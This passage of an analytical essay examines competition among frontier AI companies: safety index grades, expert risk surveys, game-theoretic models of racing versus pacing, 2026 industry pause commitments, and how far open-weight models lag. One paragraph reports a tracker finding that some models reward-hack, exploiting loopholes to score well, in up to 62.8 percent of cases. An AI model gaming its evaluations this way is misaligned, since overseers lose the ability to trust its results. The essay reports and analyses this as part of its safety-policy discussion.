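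Developers also publish more about their models than they need to in order to sell them. OpenAI releases the results of its tests for severe risks with each frontier model, usually in a document called a system card. Anthropic's new policy adds a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the remaining risk from its models and its reasons for continuing. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this. Readers can miss a weak test in a long document, but critics can at least check what the companies publish.

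Outside scrutiny has increased since then. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that by early December 2026 OpenAI had agreed to "at least some form" of letting outside evaluators work within the company. These evaluators could see a model in training, which would avoid part of the problem with last-minute tests. Others will come in because of the White House deadline for hiring safety auditors.

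The Future of Life Institute's index gives seven experts' assessment of how these gains and losses balance. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
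|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded before, four received a lower grade, three stayed the same and one improved. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control. OpenAI ranked first on risk assessment because it tests broadly and works with varied outside testers. This seems to conflict with the complaints about shortened testing, but both could be true if OpenAI runs more kinds of tests and spends less time on each.

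The fall in grades is modest evidence of decline. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition but added two, on serious incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades without any change in behaviour. The experts also chose their own weights, and the evidence does not cover the July breaches. Robert Trager, one of the seven experts, co-wrote the model of international technology races with Emery-Xu and Park. His years of studying the dangers of racing qualify him for the panel, but his role in both projects means that the grades and the theory are not wholly independent.

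The grades also don't show that competition caused the problems. The leading companies score best, and several of those behind score worst. Weaker competitors may be taking more risks to catch up, as some race models predict. They may also have less money, get less public attention and build less dangerous models. Mistral scored lowest, although it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

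Test results for the models themselves differ even more between companies. In early December the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a measure of reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Two other Google models, though, did best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

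All four companies compete with one another, so competition alone can't explain a difference that large. Management, skill and the choice of what to work on must matter a great deal. The type of model must too, because Flash is not Google's flagship. Customers' demand for reliable work may even explain the good results.

The evidence on military work is more mixed. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses and began to seek defence partnerships. Rivals may have influenced them, but defence contracts would also tempt a company without rivals. Anthropic later sacrificed a contract by refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The index's reviewers nevertheless criticised Anthropic's military work,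 including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive said that he did not know how the military had used the model.

### What specialists believe about competition

Many specialists think competition is among the greatest dangers from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons.

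Experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" over the next five years at an average of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 16.6 percent, with a margin of error from 12.0 to 21.6, if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is much lower than most people would set for a catastrophe.

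With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any of the risks. The panel evidently thought governments and companies could do something about a race. But the survey didn't specify the precautions, so one expert may have imagined strict regulation and another a voluntary agreement.

Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The question defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that increases the risk that they will release unsafe systems. Experts were therefore estimating how much harm such a race would do, and their answers aren't separate evidence that it makes releases less safe.

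The panel also overlaps with the research on races. Many of the study's contributing authors served as experts, and one contributor, The Anh Han, helped create both the repeated-race model and the experiment with paid volunteers. Only people with relevant expertise rated the severity of each risk. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

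## Whether rivals can slow down together

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey may have been thinking of precautions such as pacing, which means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

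The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have since built two models of this problem. In both, companies can watch each other and respond, which the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' one-off race can't do.

### When one company's stop leads another to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop AI at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced company's technology determines the hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits. If both stop before one occurs, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

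Each company's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. If its rival has stopped, a company should continue only while the growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if more work would raise profit at 50 percent a year, the company should continue at a hazard of 30 percent a year but stop at 60 percent. Two companies with equally advanced technology therefore eventually reach a point where pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped is no longer worth the risk.

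If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. Suppose both have reached it and one stops. The other sees this and stops too, because pulling ahead isn't worth the risk. The first company can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the race rather than leave it behind. The same logic works with more than two companies, since the last one still racing would want to stop, the one before it knows that, and so on.

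Competing companies still develop AI further than a lone company would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two companies may continue to 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high.

Suppose a company stops, but its rival takes time to notice. Until the rival notices, it keeps improving its product and taking customers from the company that stopped, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case of extreme danger. If we treat the model's unit of time as a year, racing leads to catastrophe after one year on average. Racing forever is worth 1.2 times a company's current annual profit, while a joint stop is worth 10 times. Stopping first is worth 4.7 times if the rival notices after a year on average, but only 0.7 times if the rival never notices.

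When the average delay exceeds 15 years in this example, the companies can end up racing forever, each because the other does, which would make catastrophe certain. They could still both stop, but nothing forces them to. The limit is this long because the danger is great enough to make even a slow way of ending the race worth trying. If the hazard were a little more than half as high, the limit would be about five years.

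Even if each company quickly learns what the other is doing, each would rather stop second and gain a small lead, so both may keep developing for a while past the point where they should stop. The faster they learn, the less each gains by holding out, and the less extra development takes place.

Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next let each company suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. They call such a rival "crazy", although one that simply thought the danger was exaggerated would behave the same way. With an average delay of two years, the example gives three results, depending on how likely each company thinks it is that its rival is rational:

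- Below about 9 percent, rational companies always race until catastrophe.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together at once or race for ever. Each will stop at an agreed moment if it expects the other to, but neither will go first.
- Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out, so endless racing becomes less likely. At 50 percent, two rational companies have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing for ever.

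These percentages are low because racing is so disastrous in the example, and they don't measure how much trust real companies need. The middle case is the most useful because it shows that two companies can both want to stop and be willing to, yet keep racing because they haven't set a date.

In that middle case, a modest improvement in monitoring could break up an agreement that a large improvement would support. At 8 percent trust, the companies can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep racing until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops. If news arrives faster than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

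These results assume that stopping is permanent, but a real company can resume work later. Fudenberg and Koh say that the threat of resuming could lead companies to stop earlier than the model predicts, or to race for longer. The result also changes if existing systems remain dangerous after development stops. Companies that already face a high risk of losing everything have less to protect, so they may race further.

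### Keeping development in step with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development whenever they like. It includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a company developing at full speed. A company causes risk only when its capability is above the threshold, so if it pauses there, the danger remains until safety catches up.

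An invented example shows what determines whether companies race or pace. Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, and that a company developing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's profit at a rate of 20 percent a year. Companies discount future profits at 25 percent a year, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. The table shows what each course is worth to each company, as a multiple of its current annual profit, when both start at the threshold.

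| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing |
| 15% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing |

The boundaries are hazards of 10 and 20 percent. When both companies race, each gains extra profit growth of half the difference between 40 and 20 percent, or 10 percent, so a hazard below that doesn't deter them. A company that speeds up alone gains half of 40 percent, or 20 percent. Between the two boundaries, both companies would be better off pacing, but one that slows down while its rival always races gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Above 20 percent, even a leader facing such a rival would gain by slowing down for a while.

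In the top row, the most worrying one, companies race even though they trust each other perfectly, because a catastrophe enters the model only as lost profit. A 5 percent annual risk of catastrophe may be a good bet for shareholders but terrible for everyone else. Fixing this would take a law or a much larger penalty, since no amount of communication between the companies would fix it.

Pacing also has to begin before companies get too far above the threshold. Otherwise they may prefer to keep racing, because they would lose growth and remain exposed to danger during the long wait for safety to catch up. Faster safety research shortens that wait and makes cooperation easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall to 5 and 10 percent. At a hazard of 15 percent, where companies might previously have raced, only pacing could then last.

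So far each company can see how capable the other's models are, but developers use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to a post by Amodei quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches. If rivals can see only released models, a company that secretly speeds up will have a lead before anyone notices, and its rivals will respond too late to erase it.

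In the invented example, with a hazard of 15 percent, a company gains from racing in secret only if it can hide its progress for more than about four years. At 11 percent, hiding it for eight months is enough. Pacing fails when the hazard is below the lower boundary, however short the delay in detection, and can survive any delay when the hazard is above the upper boundary. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening this delay with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and follow its internal research.

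### Why information can help or harm

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race is safest when teams don't know their relative positions. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't change it. Learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to take more risk, because it can't later reward the rival for being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can see whether a rival is holding back or speeding up and do the same, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating.

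How a company responds to news of a rival's progress can depend on whether the two have a pacing agreement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that had a pacing agreement with Anthropic would take that figure as a warning that Anthropic might be breaking it, while a company without one would mostly see a reason to hurry.

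An evaluator could instead confirm that a company has stayed within an agreed limit without publishing how capable its unreleased models are. Rivals would learn whether the company had complied, but less about how far along it is. The companies would first have to agree on a limit, which they have not done as of the end of 2026.

### What companies committed to in 2026

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. One version had 1,171 signatures, and Fudenberg and Koh counted 1,386 by September. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need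 to coordinate. Fudenberg and Koh's work on trust suggests that this could matter because a company is more likely to risk slowing down if it knows that influential people at its rivals also take the danger seriously.

Amodei followed in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls, according to his summary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the accord as a system of self-regulation with four layers of oversight, which Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

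Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal the same day. The table compares these steps with the pauses the companies made.

| Step | What it commits a company to do | Who can check |
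|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
| Embedded evaluators, promised by Anthropic and then OpenAI | Let outsiders examine its work from inside, with no limit on speed | The evaluators, as far as the company gives them access |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Stop training and testing its most capable models until it decides to resume | Mainly OpenAI |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Accept oversight, with no legal penalty for refusing | Outside auditors, once companies hire them |
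| Anthropic's training delay, announced 30 November | Wait until at least January to begin the next large training run | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Wait two weeks before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, except for safety work | Mainly Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, 30 November | Nothing until companies agree on limits | Nobody has the job yet |

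The embedded evaluators come closest to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend, and METR's estimate shows that outsiders can learn something useful about a company's speed. But Mowshowitz says the companies still have trade secrets to protect, so they haven't given evaluators the full access they promised. Evaluators can't assure rivals that a company hasn't started a training run unless they can see its training activity.

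OpenAI paused in September without knowing what its competitors would do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. OpenAI also had a new flagship on sale by then.

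These releases don't prove that rivals ignored the pause. A product launched in October may have finished training months earlier, so a slowdown in training would not affect releases until later. The delay that hides cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's second model makes restraint just as hard to notice.

Anthropic may have been slowing down at the time. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to delay training a new model by more than a month, to protect its weights from theft. The decision came soon enough after OpenAI's pause to be a response, but Anthropic has never described it as one. In November Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had caused it, and he promised to extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Anthropic also held back the general release of some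 newer models until it could detect misuse better.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic's word supports the delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The filing makes the company's word somewhat more credible, because lying to investors in a prospectus has legal consequences.

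Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, although funds that track the MSCI stock indexes also had to buy the stock at the close. Nobody can separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of those purchases, but the rise gives little support to the idea that shareholders would make a six-week delay impossible.

### A common limit that nobody has set

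OpenAI has tried to supply the missing agreement. Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reported that Jakub Pachocki first called for common limits on 22 November but gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman added that the limits should rise as safeguards improve and people's own capabilities grow. These limits closely resemble Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold.

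Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and it expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. An agreement might therefore forbid training models to score below 0.70 until monitoring meets a set standard.

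Such a number would be easier to enforce than a promise to be careful, but it has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A model can also become much more capable by reasoning through a problem in steps, without any change in its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit while its products kept getting more powerful. OpenAI's scores come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them.

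Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI did publish its perplexity scores, which gave rivals commercially sensitive information. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. When Pachocki proposed the limits, The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to them.

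OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over who should decide. OpenAI wants developers to agree on standards, so each can be cautious "without losing ground to rivals", in the words of Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and to let public agencies or licensed testers block training. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small trial of this idea.

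### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the danger. He may well be right, but sincere people can still write rules that shut out competitors. If audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million.

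Lawmakers could reduce that problem by applying the rules only to models near the frontier. A start-up that trains small models would have no compliance costs, and a limit on the leaders would give it time to catch up. It would face the rules once its models neared the frontier, when it would presumably have more money. Amodei also says that complying with new rules shouldn't shield AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. A company looking mainly for protection would have argued the opposite on both points.

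Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the video company Argil, raised a version of the same worry when he complained that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on doing the same for the officials who would control it. Splitting the work among several licensed testers, with courts to hear appeals, would limit any one official's power, but a government could still hold back one company's model for political reasons.

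Other critics distrust the companies more than the regulators. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to end its delay, and which research counts as safety work under its 14-day rule. A company under financial pressure could judge both in its own favor. Amodei largely concedes this. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Lawmakers can still learn from voluntary pauses whether a rule is practical before they impose it, but the pauses can't replace the rule, especially in the situation in the top row of the table above, where pacing is against every company's interest.

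Some people think slowing down is far from enough and want nobody to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at least until it is clear how to control it. In a video debate that Albergotti cites, the YouTuber Rob Miles said Anthropic was in a good position to deal with safety, but he would still have preferred nobody to be moving towards superintelligence. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first and because he thinks safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about whether AI can be developed safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

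Pacing works only if safety research advances. If it barely advances, keeping pace with it means almost stopping, so companies give up more. In the invented example, the lower boundary would rise from 10 percent to nearly 20, so at a hazard of 15 percent the companies would go back to racing. Companies are therefore least likely to observe a ban voluntarily when it is most necessary. This is a good argument for enforcing a ban by law, though it doesn't show that governments could agree on one.

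People who doubt that rivals can slow down together usually point to foreign competitors. Amodei estimates that US companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a leader with a nine-month lead dropped to half speed while its rival did not slow down, the lead would last 18 months. Americans could use that time for safety work without China's agreement, but the narrowing gap would also make the race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. He also wants to work with China on safety, and the White House has arranged a hotline for reporting incidents. The two policies conflict to some extent, because a country that sees the restrictions as an attempt to beat it has less reason to trust an offer to slow down.

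Even companies that wanted to agree might run into competition law. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a shared promise not to train beyond a certain perplexity could look like such an agreement. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe don't need a contract, because each only watches the other and responds, and antitrust law restricts independent decisions much less. But choosing a common limit or a stopping date is difficult without talking. Congress could solve the problem by setting the limit itself or by exempting safety agreements. OpenAI's proposal includes no specific role for governments, so this objection applies more strongly to it than to Amodei's.

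## Whether sharing research and models weakens the race

Frontier developers have not agreed to limit their pace. Sharing research and models might slow them anyway, because a company gains little from making a discovery first if it can't keep it to itself.

### Why companies hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much difference this could make. Gan models three American companies from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research, which makes its models more powerful.

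More capable models are more dangerous, but accumulated safety knowledge reduces the danger. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer at that stage.

Companies hurry partly because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance from 33 to 55 percent. Companies also hurry because each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go, even though a catastrophe at one would wipe out all three.

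Let V be the hazard, added up over the whole period, that the industry would avoid if all three companies took a month longer. A company that takes a month longer by itself avoids only a third of that. It also receives its earnings a month later, which costs it 0.25 percent of their value, and its poorer chance at the prize costs another 2.5 percent. So it slows down only if

V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%, which means that V must exceed about 8.3%.

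A common rule that slowed all three companies would avoid all of V without changing any company's chance of winning. The companies would gain from it whenever V exceeded 0.25 percent. Since V shrinks as they slow down, the lower threshold leads to a much slower pace.

### If every company published its findings at once

Suppose instead that every company publishes each capability finding immediately, so that all three build on the same research. If one of them cuts back, it now delays the shared research by only a third of a month. It still avoids a third of V, but its earnings arrive only a third of a month later, and nobody gets ahead of it. It slows down if

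V/3 > 0.25%/3, which means that V must exceed 0.25%.

That is the threshold under the common rule, and the companies reach it without any rule about speed. No company can pull ahead, so the contest disappears. The externality also disappears, because rivals now share the benefits of a company's speed as well as the danger. The table shows the results. The 37 months come from Gan's formula for the length of the period.

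| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They publish everything at once, or follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

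The 18 months and the 75 percent in the top row are assumptions; the model produces only the lower rows. Gan took both assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted how strongly the prize motivates companies until racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, sharing or a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

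Spending 0.06 percent on capability research is also close to stopping it altogether. A common rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent. Going slowly helps only if safety knowledge grows with time. Otherwise, it would just prolong the danger, and neither sharing nor a rule would give companies a reason to slow down.

Gan leaves out the usual objection to sharing, which is that companies won't pay for research if their rivals get the results free. That drop in spending would probably slow capability research further, but it could also leave safety research underfunded, since both draw on the same money.

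One company restraining itself achieves much less than all three doing so. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the improvement from applying the same cut to all three. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one company could even lead its rivals to speed up.

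Sharing safety findings would lower the risk too, but it wouldn't remove either reason to hurry. If sharing made safety research 25 percent more productive and companies kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, which would bring the chance back up to 66 percent and undo about a quarter of the gain.

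### Sharing compared with adding competitors

Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. The chance of a catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. This is consistent with the result about sharing, because each additional company with secret research is another rival to beat, and as companies are added, each bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates. Without secret research, the number of companies doesn't affect the threshold, which is 0.25 percent for two companies or for twenty, as long as the extra companies don't add danger simply by existing.

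People use "opening up AI" to mean both letting more groups compete and weakening the race between them, and a policy intended to do the second may only do the first. For example, publishing a model's weights lets a group that could never have afforded to train that model build on it. If the leading companies keep their newest methods secret, this adds a competitor without weakening the race.

Partial sharing might even make the race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when the teams are equal. Companies that publish everything are also equal, yet Gan finds them very cautious. In Gan's ideal case, any advance goes straight to everybody, so no company can pull ahead by cutting corners, as a team can in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Releases that narrow the gaps between companies but still let one pull ahead would leave the industry closer to the dangerous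 race.

### What developers actually share

Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of the ideal because they arrive late, leave out private research and reach rivals abroad.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that most open models are released as finished weights, without the data or code that produced them. A rival can use the weights to run the model, adapt it and train another model on its answers. But the rival can't learn from them which experiments failed or how to build the next model, which is what companies in a race most want to know.

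Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must outscore the closed one rather than come within the margin of error.

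The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The table adds two later estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

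| Who measured | What they measured | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from the first half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
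| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The lag AISI measured shrank, but the open models it tested had not yet matched the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

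The general figures for the lag may also be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers couldn't see.

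Even if the leaders published everything after a delay of only four months, companies would still have a reason to race. By Gan's formula, a four-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent, and a six-month lead raises it to 44 percent.

But the leaders don't publish everything after four months either. The open-weight models closest to the frontier come mostly from other companies, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. The open-weight lag therefore measures how quickly competitors catch up, through their own research or by learning from the leaders' products. It is a very poor measure of how quickly the leaders share, so current conditions look more like a race with more competitors than like Gan's ideal.

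The Chinese releases also complicate the worry that sharing would help foreign rivals, because American companies can currently download China's best open models, while Chinese companies can't download the best American ones. But if American companies published all their findings and Chinese companies kept theirs private, the Americans would slow down and give up their lead. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, and Gan notes that sharing only among domestic companies would require a limit on foreign access. Such a limit seems hard to enforce on research that anyone can read.

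### Whether close followers slow the leaders

Competitors that release open weights could still slow the leaders by shrinking the prize for winning. In Gan's model, if the prize makes up 25 percent of the industry's value instead of 50 percent, racing companies cut capability research to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent.

Free models could also make the leading companies hurry. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month until a free equivalent appears. If that takes four months instead of twelve, the model earns $4 billion instead of $12 billion, so an expensive model is harder to justify. But a company with large computing bills would then need a new model every four months to keep its income steady.

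DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 gave some evidence on whether sharing research and models weakens the race. Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, though its shares rose about 9 percent the next day.

OpenAI responded by bringing some products forward. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reports that Altman called R1 impressive, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and added, "we will pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* quotes the rest of the post, in which he said that OpenAI would mostly continue with its existing research plans.

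Meta reacted more dramatically, reportedly assembling four teams to study DeepSeek's success (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*). Sherwood News later reported that executives feared Llama 4, then in development, would do worse than R1, and that the company rushed to give Llama the same ability to reason in steps. The Llama 4 launch, months later, was bungled and incomplete.

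Both companies seem to have hurried, and neither is reported to have slowed down. But the evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one public post and reports about Meta's internal discussions, and launching a finished product early doesn't necessarily speed up research or reduce testing. R1 was also surprisingly cheap, so a closed model at the same price might have caused much of the same alarm.

R1 was a poor test of whether free models reduce the profits AI companies are competing for, because few customers could replace a paid model with it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

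These newer models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with the $15.17 it paid for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for the older Opus 4.5.

So far, sharing research and models has not made leading the race unprofitable enough to slow it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue for the whole first half of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training that autumn, but they cited safety and security. Customers seem willing to pay a great deal for a lead of a few months, at least while each new model can do valuable work that the last one couldn't. If progress slowed and free models became good enough for most work, the profits from leading could shrink quickly.

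### Why companies give models away

Companies that publish weights usually have a business reason. A developer that is behind loses few sales by giving its model away, and it gains users while making the leaders' older models harder to sell. Outside programmers may also improve the model or build tools around it.

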